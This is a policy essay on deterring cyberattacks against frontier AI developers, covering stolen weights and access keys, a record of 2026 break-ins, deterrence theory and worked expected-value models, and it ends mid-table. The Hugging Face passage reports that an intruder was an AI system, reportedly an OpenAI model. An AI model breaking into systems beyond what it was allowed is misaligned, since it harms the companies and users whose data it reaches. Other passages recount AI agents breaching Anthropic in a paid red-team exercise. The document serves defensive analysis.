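# Deterring Cyberattacks on AI Developers: Attack Costs, Attribution and Penalties

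## What attackers want from AI developers, and what deterrence means

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model takes billions of dollars, specialised chips and scarce staff, but the finished model is a set of computer files that an intruder with access can copy in hours. These companies also hold the methods behind the models, their users' private data and a great deal of computing power. Criminals, competitors and intelligence services all have reasons to want some of this. Deterrence means trying to discourage them from attacking, either by making a break-in unlikely to be worthwhile or by threatening a penalty afterwards.

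Deterring hackers is more like deterring burglars than deterring a nuclear attack. It succeeds when there are fewer attempts, especially on the things that matter most. The political scientist Joseph Nye pointed out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention, whereas no state expects to prevent every cyberattack.

### The assets and the people who want them

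The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model without its owner's consent. Attackers may also want algorithmic insights, which are the methods, code and know-how that let a developer train better models or train them more cheaply. A thief who takes only these still has to pay for a training run, but can skip much of the experimentation that would otherwise come first. Some of this knowledge is in source code, some is in internal documents and chat messages, and some is only in people's heads. Intruders can also search source code for flaws that would give them further access.

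Customer data is valuable because so many people confide in AI systems. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare.

Attackers also steal computing capacity, which they use in place rather than take away. A business that builds on an AI model pays by usage and identifies itself with an access key, which works like a long password. Criminals steal these keys, then run models on the owner's account or sell the access, and the owner is billed for the usage. Security researchers call this LLMJacking, after large language models (LLMs). Researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves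 companies with cloud bills* (2026). One reseller, Jet Night, advertises unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe that only stolen keys make such a price profitable. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. The direct losses often fall on AI developers' customers, and Mandiant's cases came from finance, retail, technology and transport.

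An intruder's next step depends on the aim. Copying files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. Extortionists have to alert the owner, because they want to be paid for keeping stolen data private or for unlocking systems. An intruder may also spy on users by reading what particular people have typed into a chatbot, or commit sabotage by damaging or quietly altering a model, its training data or the software around it. Nye distinguishes "exploitation", which moves confidential information out of the victim's systems, from "attack", which disrupts or destroys. Most serious intrusions are exploitation, though a defender who finds hostile code in a network cannot always tell at first what it was meant to do.

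Criminals mostly want money, and they have begun to specialise. Google's researchers saw one group break into companies while another ran the resale business. Insiders, meaning employees and contractors, already have access that an outsider would have to gain. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on the unproven accusation that he had hidden a recorder in the USB port of a television in the executive meeting room.

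Rival firms gain most from weights and insights, and they can hide their involvement by working through contractors. A rival may not need to break in, since distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, works through the interface that every paying customer uses. Attackers can also combine a break-in with distillation. On 16 October 2026, intruders attacked the part of OpenCode, a tool for programmers, that manages users' AI access keys. Users reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, and OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). If OpenCode is right, the intruders wanted the models' outputs as training data and left users to pay for them.

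State services, above all intelligence agencies, have the most money and patience and the widest range of uses for a break-in. They may want a model for their own industry or armed forces, the conversations of a few chosen users, or a foothold for later disruption. Bengio and colleagues find growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks and write that state-associated groups are among them, though this finding rests on security analyses by AI companies. These kinds of attacker also overlap, because a state can recruit an insider or hire a gang, and the victim may see only the insider or the gang.

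### The record of break-ins

By April 2023 a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online employee forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024). In the terms used above, this was a theft of algorithmic insights, whose value is unknown. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, and that the hacker did not appear to have ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The *New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024, about fifteen months after OpenAI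 told its employees, but did not name the hacker.

In 2025, someone broke into Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with analytics software. OpenAI warned customers that the exposed information might include names, email addresses and account identifiers. These details are less secret than model weights, but they help a fraudster write a convincing message to the right person. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and did not name an intruder.

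There are more cases from 2026, and the people behind the two that went deepest into frontier developers wanted to publicize what they had done. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) attributes the claim that they reached the repository to Hacktron itself. The team then reported the flaws to OpenAI. According to Infobae, the researchers spent under $3,000 on AI usage and received a $6,500 reward.

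In October, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-driven cyber operations to the US government, broke into Anthropic's systems through third-party business software. Its staff had tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then succeeded in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, Slack messages and contact details for some customers and partners. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach any source code or weights, that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral broke the rules of the reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done.

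Both companies have an interest in their own version of events. An alarming report is good advertising for Cathedral, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The closest thing to a neutral opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. Infobae plausibly suggests that an AI developer is in effect two companies, one that guards its models closely and one that pays salaries and sells licences using the same software as any other business. The intruders came in through the second. They may still have been able to take something of value, since meeting transcripts and code repositories tend to contain algorithmic insights.

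Other intrusions hit companies around the frontier developers. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field, found in July that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, which would have been more alarming because anyone can download them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the intruder was an AI system, which OpenAI identified as one of its own models.

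Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October. In the first, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customer accounts. Investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, which Fireworks did not name (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the second, on 24 October, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and Fireworks gave no information about who they were (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

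The damage spread well beyond Fireworks. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data, including driving-licence numbers. The coding company Cursor traced a second problem to a key it had given Fireworks. The intruder obtained the key, found further credentials and used them to publish a malicious software extension, so the data theft led to tampering with a product that programmers install on their own machines.

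The Fireworks incident was part of a wave of cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI programmers that reported incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no common flaw and not enough evidence to attribute all the incidents to one group. In several incidents, the intruders were after access keys. Wiz tracked two stolen keys and found that the same program tested both, the first time within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use began days later, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours on one key and 1.7 million in 13 hours on the other. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident.

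As of mid-November 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. In the Fireworks case, the first breach affected what the company called "incomplete models", and the second exposed model weights, according to Inc. Russia. But Fireworks gives its customers access to open models, whose weights anyone can already download, so the loss most likely involved versions that customers had adapted for themselves.

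The public record names no state service as the culprit, which is roughly what one would expect whether or not state services had broken in. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach private for over a year, copying a file leaves the original in place, and capable states can hide their intrusions well. The record is therefore skewed towards researchers who publish their exploits and criminals whose thefts show up on a bill. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind for policymakers an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

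### Denial, punishment and two further means

Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe that they will lose more from an act than they can expect to gain. A strong defence may stop a break-in, but it will not deter attackers who do not know about it.

Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the attack. The penalty can differ in kind from the attack. Nye cites Martin Libicki's ladder of responses, which runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber operations to physical and finally nuclear force. Any of these responses requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack, with a stated degree of confidence. Attackers slow this down by routing their traffic through servers in several countries, working through proxies and planting false clues. Even after finding the right machine, investigators still have to find the person who gave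 the order. After hackers took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many observers blamed Russia, but in 2015 the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. A government that had quickly retaliated against Russia would have punished the wrong party. Misattribution also weakens deterrence, because attackers who expect someone else to be blamed have little reason to fear even a severe penalty.

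Nye argues that punishment may still deter attackers, because attribution comes in degrees, governments can draw on spies as well as network forensics, and attackers never know how good the evidence against them is. He also mentions a penalty that doesn't require identifying the attacker. The victim publishes the attacker's code so that others can fix the flaws it relied on, and an expensive zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it) loses its value.

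Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or not worth the effort. A defender can practise it without knowing who might attack. Mostly this means using up the attacker's time and money, but a defender can also reduce what the attacker gains from a successful break-in. For example, Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims discovered that their keys had been stolen and cancelled them. Nye expects good defences to stop most unsophisticated attackers, but expects at least some operations by the military or intelligence agencies of a major power to get through.

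Nye adds entanglement and norms to these two classical means, though he grants that purists would not call either one deterrence. Entanglement means that the attacker has ties to the victim that would make a successful attack harm both. In 2009, for example, the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan, but the central bank pointed out what this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Norms deter a state that fears others would think worse of it. Chicago Policy Review's *Creating Safe Cyberspace* (2017) notes in its account of Nye's argument that neither has much effect on a country like North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose. Entanglement needs no attribution, because the attack harms the attacker whether or not anyone finds out who did it, but norms depend more on attribution, since it is hard to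 shame an unidentified attacker.

How well deterrence works depends on who is being deterred and from what. Nye thinks it may be easier to deter a major state such as China from acts of force than to deter non-state actors from lesser acts. This offers AI developers little reassurance, because a gang that resells stolen keys has few ties to lose, and a state that copies a model is committing espionage, which falls well short of force and which states have always practised on one another.

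## The attacker's decision as a calculation

A gang and an intelligence service can consider the same AI developer as a target and reach opposite decisions, because they value a successful attack differently and have different things to lose. Economists can include these differences in one calculation, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it has a higher expected utility than any other use of his time and resources. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to someone, and expected utility is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Becker thought that criminals differ from other people in the benefits and costs they face rather than in their basic motives, and governments can change some of those benefits and costs.

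### Building the rule

Becker's offender is sure of his income from the offence and pays a penalty only if a court convicts him. If he cares only about the average result, the offence is worth its income minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction. A hacker can't be sure of the income, so the rule has to allow for failure. Call the value of the prize V, the chance of getting it p and the cost of trying C. If nobody ever punished hackers, an attack would be worthwhile whenever

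pV − C > 0

C includes more than tools and wages. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) also counts the cost of finding a suitable victim and of turning access into money. Becker compares crime with the offender's other activities, so C also includes what the same hackers could have earned by attacking someone else.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which models how attacking and defending strategies spread through a population, states this inequality in terms of the defender's chance of blocking an attack. Attacking a defended target stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 1 − C/V. If an attack costs 5% of the prize's value, the defender has to block more than 95% of attempts.

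Punishment makes the defender's job a little easier. It takes two steps, since someone has to identify the attacker and someone then has to act on it. Call the chance of identification q, the chance that identification brings a penalty r, and the size of the penalty S. The expected penalty is then qrS. The attacker risks it whether or not the break-in succeeds, so the full rule is to attack if

pV − C − qrS > 0

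Moving the two costs to the other side and dividing by V gives the break-even probability, the chance of success below which the attack is no longer worth attempting:

break-even p = (C + qrS) / V

### Two invented attackers

The figures in this table are made up to show how the rule works. They are not estimates of any real group or model.

| | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize (V) | $20 million | $5 billion |
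| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of the attack (C) | $1 million | $50 million |
| Chance of identification (q) | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that a penalty follows (r) | 20% | 30% |
| Size of the penalty (S) | $10 million | $500 million |
| Expected prize (pV) | $2 million | $1 billion |
| Expected penalty (qrS) | $0.6 million | $120 million |
| Expected gain | $0.4 million | $830 million |
| Break-even probability | 8% | 3.4% |

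The criminal group's expected profit is small enough that any of several changes could eliminate it. If better security raises the cost of the attack to $1.5 million, the group can expect to lose $0.1 million. It can also expect a loss if its chance of success falls below 8%, or if the police can identify it more than half the time.

For the state service, by contrast, doubling the cost of the attack to $100 million still leaves an expected gain of $780 million. The cost would have to rise more than seventeenfold to eliminate that gain. Even certain punishment would not deter it, because a guaranteed $500 million penalty leaves a gain of $450 million. At the original odds of punishment, the penalty would have to reach about $4 billion. The defender could instead make the prize less valuable, but V would have to fall to $850 million. The remaining option is to reduce the chance of success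 from 20% to below 3.4%.

A defender who reaches that point may still not be safe, because attackers can try again. The p in the rule is the chance of success over a whole campaign. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability a, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. At 10% per attempt, this is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten.

Repeating a losing attack pays when later attempts are cheap, but if every attempt costs and risks as much as the first, the attacker only repeats the loss. Suppose the defender reduces the state service's chance of success to 3% per attempt, so that a single attempt loses $20 million on average. Suppose also that the service can reuse its tools and staff, so each further attempt costs only $5 million, and that it faces one penalty for the whole campaign. Ten attempts then have a 26% chance of at least one success and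 an expected gain of about $1.1 billion. To make this campaign unprofitable, the defender would have to keep the chance of success per attempt below about 0.4%.

The assumptions in this example favor the attacker. Ten attempts that run into the same obstacle are not independent, and each failure may alert the defender or leave evidence that helps identify the intruder. The risk from repeated attempts therefore depends on whether the defender notices failures and learns from them.

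AI may also raise the chance of success on each attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares an attacker's chance of success with and without AI, and finds that the best AI of the time improved it in all but two scenarios. The exceptions were espionage by attackers in the top grade of the research organisation RAND's five-grade scale, who presumably had little left to gain, and a data breach by attackers in the second-lowest grade. These results are modelled and assume that defences don't improve.

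### One target or millions

Most computer crime is unlike either example. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs little more when the number of victims doubles. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost.

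A mass attack can reach far more people than a targeted one for the same money. In one documented campaign, spammers sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If they only broke even, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach 386 people for the same amount, or roughly 900,000 times fewer. A better success rate makes up very little of this difference. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. On these figures, the targeted attacker would still have to take about 200,000 times as much from each victim to match the spammers' earnings.

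She can only do this if a few targets hold most of the value and she can tell from outside which ones they are. Most people are safe from her because they are not worth an hour of her time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the name of someone's dog. This may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Even when good targets exist, searching for them can use up the profit. In an example by Herley, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, so she has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones.

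An AI developer offers this attacker almost everything she needs. A handful of companies hold the most capable models and advertise this to customers and investors, so she doesn't have to search for targets. These companies lack the obscurity that protects ordinary users.

AI developers also don't benefit from being slightly harder to break into than other companies. A mass attacker who meets resistance moves on to the next victim, but a targeted attacker looks for another way into the same company. Cathedral's AI agents, for example, found a way into Anthropic after Cathedral's own staff had failed. Herley thinks the old doctrine of defending against every possible attack is absurd for two billion internet users but appropriate where the stakes are very high. Frontier developers probably face stakes that high, at least for their weights.

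A criminal who breaks in still has to turn what they steal into money. Herley notes that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and criminals run short of people willing to receive the money. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. A gang with a stolen frontier model would have a similar problem, since it would need a discreet buyer or a great deal of hardware, whereas a state can use the model itself. This difference is the main reason V is set so much lower for the criminal group than for the state service. It also helps explain why criminals have mostly targeted access keys, which they can resell within days.

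The difference between the two kinds of attack may be shrinking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the value of a criminal attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it. This explains why criminals have tended to leave unpopular software alone. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. If a language model can find simple flaws cheaply, obscure programs become worth attacking, and AI developers and their suppliers may well depend on some of them. A language model can also read through a victim's files and work out what that victim would pay to protect, which used to take a person.

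In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues expected language models to be of little benefit to states, which already had the resources they needed, and thought the models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws. If Cathedral's account of its break-in is right, their view of the models' ability to find flaws soon became outdated.

### Certainty and severity

The rule multiplies q, r and S together, so doubling the chance of identification has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Since catching people is expensive, a government could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely. Becker derived this result for offenders who care only about the average outcome, but he also cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. He concluded that offenders must like risk,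 because someone who enjoys a gamble is less deterred by a small chance of a severe penalty than by a large chance of a mild one with the same average.

For ordinary theft, there is a simpler explanation of why certainty of punishment deters more than severity. A reference entry on FindLaw describes a version of the economic model in which a convicted offender loses the loot as well as receiving a penalty. A higher chance of conviction makes both losses more likely, so it can deter more than a harsher sentence even if offenders aren't risk-seeking. But a thief who has copied an AI model may well keep it, since seizing one copy leaves the others. If the state service in the example lost what it stole whenever it was punished, its expected gain would fall from $830 million to $590 million. Certainty may therefore lose part of its usual advantage over severity when the stolen goods are files.

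Later research provides better evidence than Becker had for the importance of certain punishment. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin discusses five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had an arrest rate about 20% lower than that of a comparable group, though the cost of such sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. The other three studies found no deterrent effect. One examined harsher sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, and two examined teenagers reaching the age at which they are tried as adults. Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little, while a short and nearly certain one can deter crime.

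Nagin finds stronger effects from policing. Street robbery rose sharply when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, and crime around the National Mall fell when Washington moved more police there during terrorism alerts. But the certainty of punishment depends on arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, and Nagin cautions that nearly all the evidence concerns arrest. In the terms of the rule, the evidence supports raising q and leaves open whether raising r would help.

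Nagin's account of how police deter crime gives governments a reason to be cautious about spending their money on attribution. He thinks police work mainly as sentinels, by being visibly present before anything happens, and he finds little sign that faster responses or better investigations make arrest more likely. Attribution is an investigation after the event. Monitoring that catches intruders while they are still inside the network is closer to an officer on the street, and it lowers p as well as raising q. Denmark is another reason for caution, because fraud rose less than robbery when the police disappeared, and a break-in from another country is more like fraud. The evidence is a fair guide to criminals whom the police can reach, but a poor guide to intelligence services.

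Part of the penalty can come from outside the courts. Nagin suggests that arrest deters people partly because they would lose their friends' respect and their social and economic standing, whatever the sentence. A company caught with a rival's weights could likewise lose customers and investors before a trial began. An anonymous gang has much less to lose in this way.

Paternoster and Iovanni discuss the hypothesis that harsher penalties deter only when punishment is likely enough to be a credible threat. If so, tripling the penalty for the criminal group in the example, which has a 6% chance of punishment, might change less than the formula implies. The formula also ignores delays in punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its likelihood but ahead of its severity. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, because researchers have studied it little and some offenders would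 rather get a prison term over with.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

Some attackers value gains other than money. Becker allowed for this by defining the offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", and Carlini and colleagues list early hackers who acted out of curiosity or ideology. The Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI probably valued the publicity more than their reward.

States are harder to fit into this calculation. One could set V at what a government would otherwise pay for the same result, for instance by training its own model. This estimate fails if the government can't get the chips or people it needs at any price, or if its leaders believe that falling behind would endanger the country. As V grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero and no realistic penalty would deter the attack. Herley makes the same point about unlimited gains in general, which mean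 the defender must again block everything.

The example may still understate how much cost matters to a state. An intelligence service has a limited number of skilled teams, and a team that spends a year on an AI developer can't spend that year breaking into a foreign ministry. The service would therefore rank targets by what they yield for the effort, instead of attacking every target that shows a gain. Doubling the cost in the example reduces the gain by only 6%, but the gain per dollar spent falls from about $17 to about $8. If the service has other good targets, that drop could be enough for it to send the team elsewhere.

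The people who decide on an attack may also not bear the penalties for it. Sanctions can hurt a country's exporters while the officers behind the break-in get promoted. If the service bears only a tenth of the $500 million penalty, its expected penalty drops from $120 million to $12 million and its break-even probability from 3.4% to 1.2%. But officials don't collect the $5 billion either, and an embarrassing failure can end a career even if the operation was a good bet for the state, which could make them more cautious than their government would like. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without knowing who approves such operations and how their superiors treat failure.

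Finally, attackers act on their own estimate of the odds. Becker's approach doesn't require perfect knowledge, but a good defence may not deter attackers who underestimate it. Suppose the criminal group thinks it has a 10% chance of success when the true figure is 5%. It will attack and lose $0.6 million on average, but it will still get in 5% of the time. Mistakes about punishment are common too. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs says harsher sentences deter crime poorly partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes.

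Experience can make attackers bolder. The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes passages from Nagin's 2013 review reporting that experienced offenders rate the risk of punishment lower than novices do, and that people judge this risk partly by their own success at avoiding arrest. For the most capable state services, a low estimate may be accurate. A service that has broken into foreign companies for twenty years without consequences has good reason to put its chance of punishment near zero, and it is unlikely to change that estimate because a government announces a tougher policy.

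## What a stolen model is worth, and for how long

In the invented example, the criminal group valued its prize at $20 million and the state service valued its own at $5 billion. Real thieves' valuations of the same files could differ that much, because a stolen model is worth only what it adds beyond the thief's other options. The thief could instead train a model, rent one by subscription, download a free one or distil one, which is often cheaper than theft.

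### The thief's other options

A thief who would otherwise train a model saves the cost of training. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND researcher cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He thought the real saving was a lot higher, since these figures leave out talent and infrastructure. Infrastructure can cost far more than a training run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A rival that already has chips and staff saves roughly the cost of the final training run by stealing the weights. A newcomer also avoids some of the hardware spending,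 though it still needs chips to run the model.

For a thief close to the frontier, time may matter more than money. The stolen model's value is then the number of months it saves, multiplied by what a month is worth to that thief. Any thief can download the best free models, which trail the frontier by months, so a theft may save only months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage, and Nevo also spoke of years. That may be right if the comparison is with what the thief could build alone.

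A company could also sell access to the stolen model. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights on servers, claims that a competitor could do this at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the owner's advantage entirely. This seems too strong, since the competitor would have to win customers while hiding where its product came from. Adding the revenue to the saved training cost would also count the same benefit twice, because a company that would have trained the model anyway gains the saving, while one that couldn't have trained it gains the profit.

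Criminals can rent most released models for the price of a subscription, so theft mainly gives them freedom from the owner's rules. They could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and the owner could no longer monitor them or close their account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely. This freedom is worth little for ordinary fraud, because free models offer it too. An intelligence service may value it much more, since it could ask a stolen model about its targets without showing the questions to a foreign company. Separately from wanting the model, a state may also value halting a rival.

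The ransom a thief can demand for a stolen model depends on what the owner would lose from a leak rather than on how the thief could use the model. An extortionist therefore needs no chips or customers. But the owner can't check that the thief has deleted every copy, so it has reason to pay much less than a leak would cost.

### What the thief still has to supply

Nevo called what a thief needs beyond the weights "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing them. The thief has to know the model's exact architecture, which the weights don't always reveal, and needs people who can deploy the model. When Nevo spoke in 2024, running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

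*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each answer, and anyone running a stolen copy has to pay for that extra computing. A thief who wanted to use the model as widely as its owner does would spend far more on running it than the owner spent on training it.

The two views are compatible, because the cost depends on how much the thief uses the model. At half a cent per 1,000 tokens, a spy agency could process a billion tokens of intercepted messages for $5,000. A commercial service that handled a trillion tokens a day would cost $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. Running costs therefore limit a stolen model's value much more for a competitor than for a spy agency.

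*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also describes a future in which training runs stop growing and only the cost of running models rises, so that newer weights are no more valuable to steal than older ones. This has not happened so far. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year.

Chips are the hardest of these needs to meet. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company that can't afford enough computing to train a frontier model has the most to gain by stealing one. But it also can't serve the stolen model to many customers, so it would do better to keep the model for its own researchers.

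### How quickly the lead disappears

Stolen weights lose value even if nobody discovers the theft. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a model of any given ability to about a quarter each year. A model that would cost $400 million to reproduce today would cost about $200 million in six months and $100 million in a year.

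Free models can reduce the value faster still. The research institute Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points, or four months. Epoch also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take nearly seven months. Much of the difference arises because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

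How long stolen weights stay ahead depends on how long a trailing developer will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this forward-looking gap from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was where the trailing developer is now. Epoch measures the backward-looking gap, but its scores also allow a rough estimate of the forward-looking one. Successive versions of Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, outscored OpenAI's o3 about nine months after its release, GPT-5 after eight months and GPT-5.3 Codex after five. The margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

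The lead may last longer than this. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because companies don't always release their best models. But the free models are now good enough to compete for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

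For a worked example, suppose a thief takes a model that leads the best free one by 8 points, and free models improve by 14 points a year. The lead disappears in about seven months. Suppose also that the model would earn the thief $40 million a month at first, and that this income shrinks in proportion to the lead. The total is half of 7 × $40 million, or $140 million. If the thief needs t months before the model is in use, the value left is

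V = $140 million × ((7 − t) / 7)²

| Months before use | Lead remaining | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 points | $140 million |
| 1 | 6.9 points | $103 million |
| 2 | 5.7 points | $71 million |
| 3 | 4.6 points | $46 million |
| 4 | 3.4 points | $26 million |
| 5 | 2.3 points | $11 million |

A thief who loses the first two of seven months loses about half the model's value, because the early months are the most profitable. If the attack costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success, the model has to be worth more than $50 million for the thief to profit on average, even with no risk of punishment. A three-month delay is therefore enough to make this attack unprofitable. The delay can come from copying the files slowly, getting the model to run or looking for a buyer.

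Time that intruders spend inside the company before a model exists doesn't reduce the model's value to them. The SolarWinds hackers, who hid their access in a software update, spent about 14 months undetected inside their victims' networks, by the estimate Nevo cited. In the year after it released o3, OpenAI set six new records on Epoch's index. An intruder who went undetected for 14 months could copy each new model as it appeared, so depreciation would hardly matter.

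Depreciation also matters less for some uses. Nevo was most worried about someone using a model to do something terrible, and a stolen model is no less useful for that if the developer has a better one a few months later. The thief's advantage over people who waited ends when everyone else gets the same ability, but the harm doesn't go away.

### Insights can outlast the model

A thief who takes an algorithmic insight instead of weights still has to train a model, but can use the insight in every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and consider some insights more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have made all their later models more useful.

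A stolen insight is valuable until a better method replaces it or the thief would have discovered it anyway, which can take weeks or years. Its value also depends on how easily it transfers to other models, and on whether the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. RAND does not try to price particular insights, but a hypothetical example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a method cuts the computing needed for training by 20%. A rival that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $200 million a year. The theft is worth $400 million if the rival would have needed two years to find the method, and $50 million if it would have needed three months. A thief that spends $10 million a year on training would save only $2 million a year, though it could sell the method to someone with a larger budget.

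Valuable insights are often easy to convey. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. A developer can keep weights on central servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and use them every day.

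This is why RAND's list of ways to steal insights goes beyond hacking techniques. It contains 44 attack vectors in nine categories. RAND identified 38 of them in its earlier work on weights. The six new ones mostly involve people and places, such as drawing out employees in conversation, approaching former employees and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The experts RAND consulted rated several vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs.

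RAND then describes five levels of protection, each meant to counter a stronger class of attacker than the last. The levels add to the measures that protect weights, and they differ mainly in how strictly the company divides up its knowledge.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the company separates its insights |
|---|---|---|
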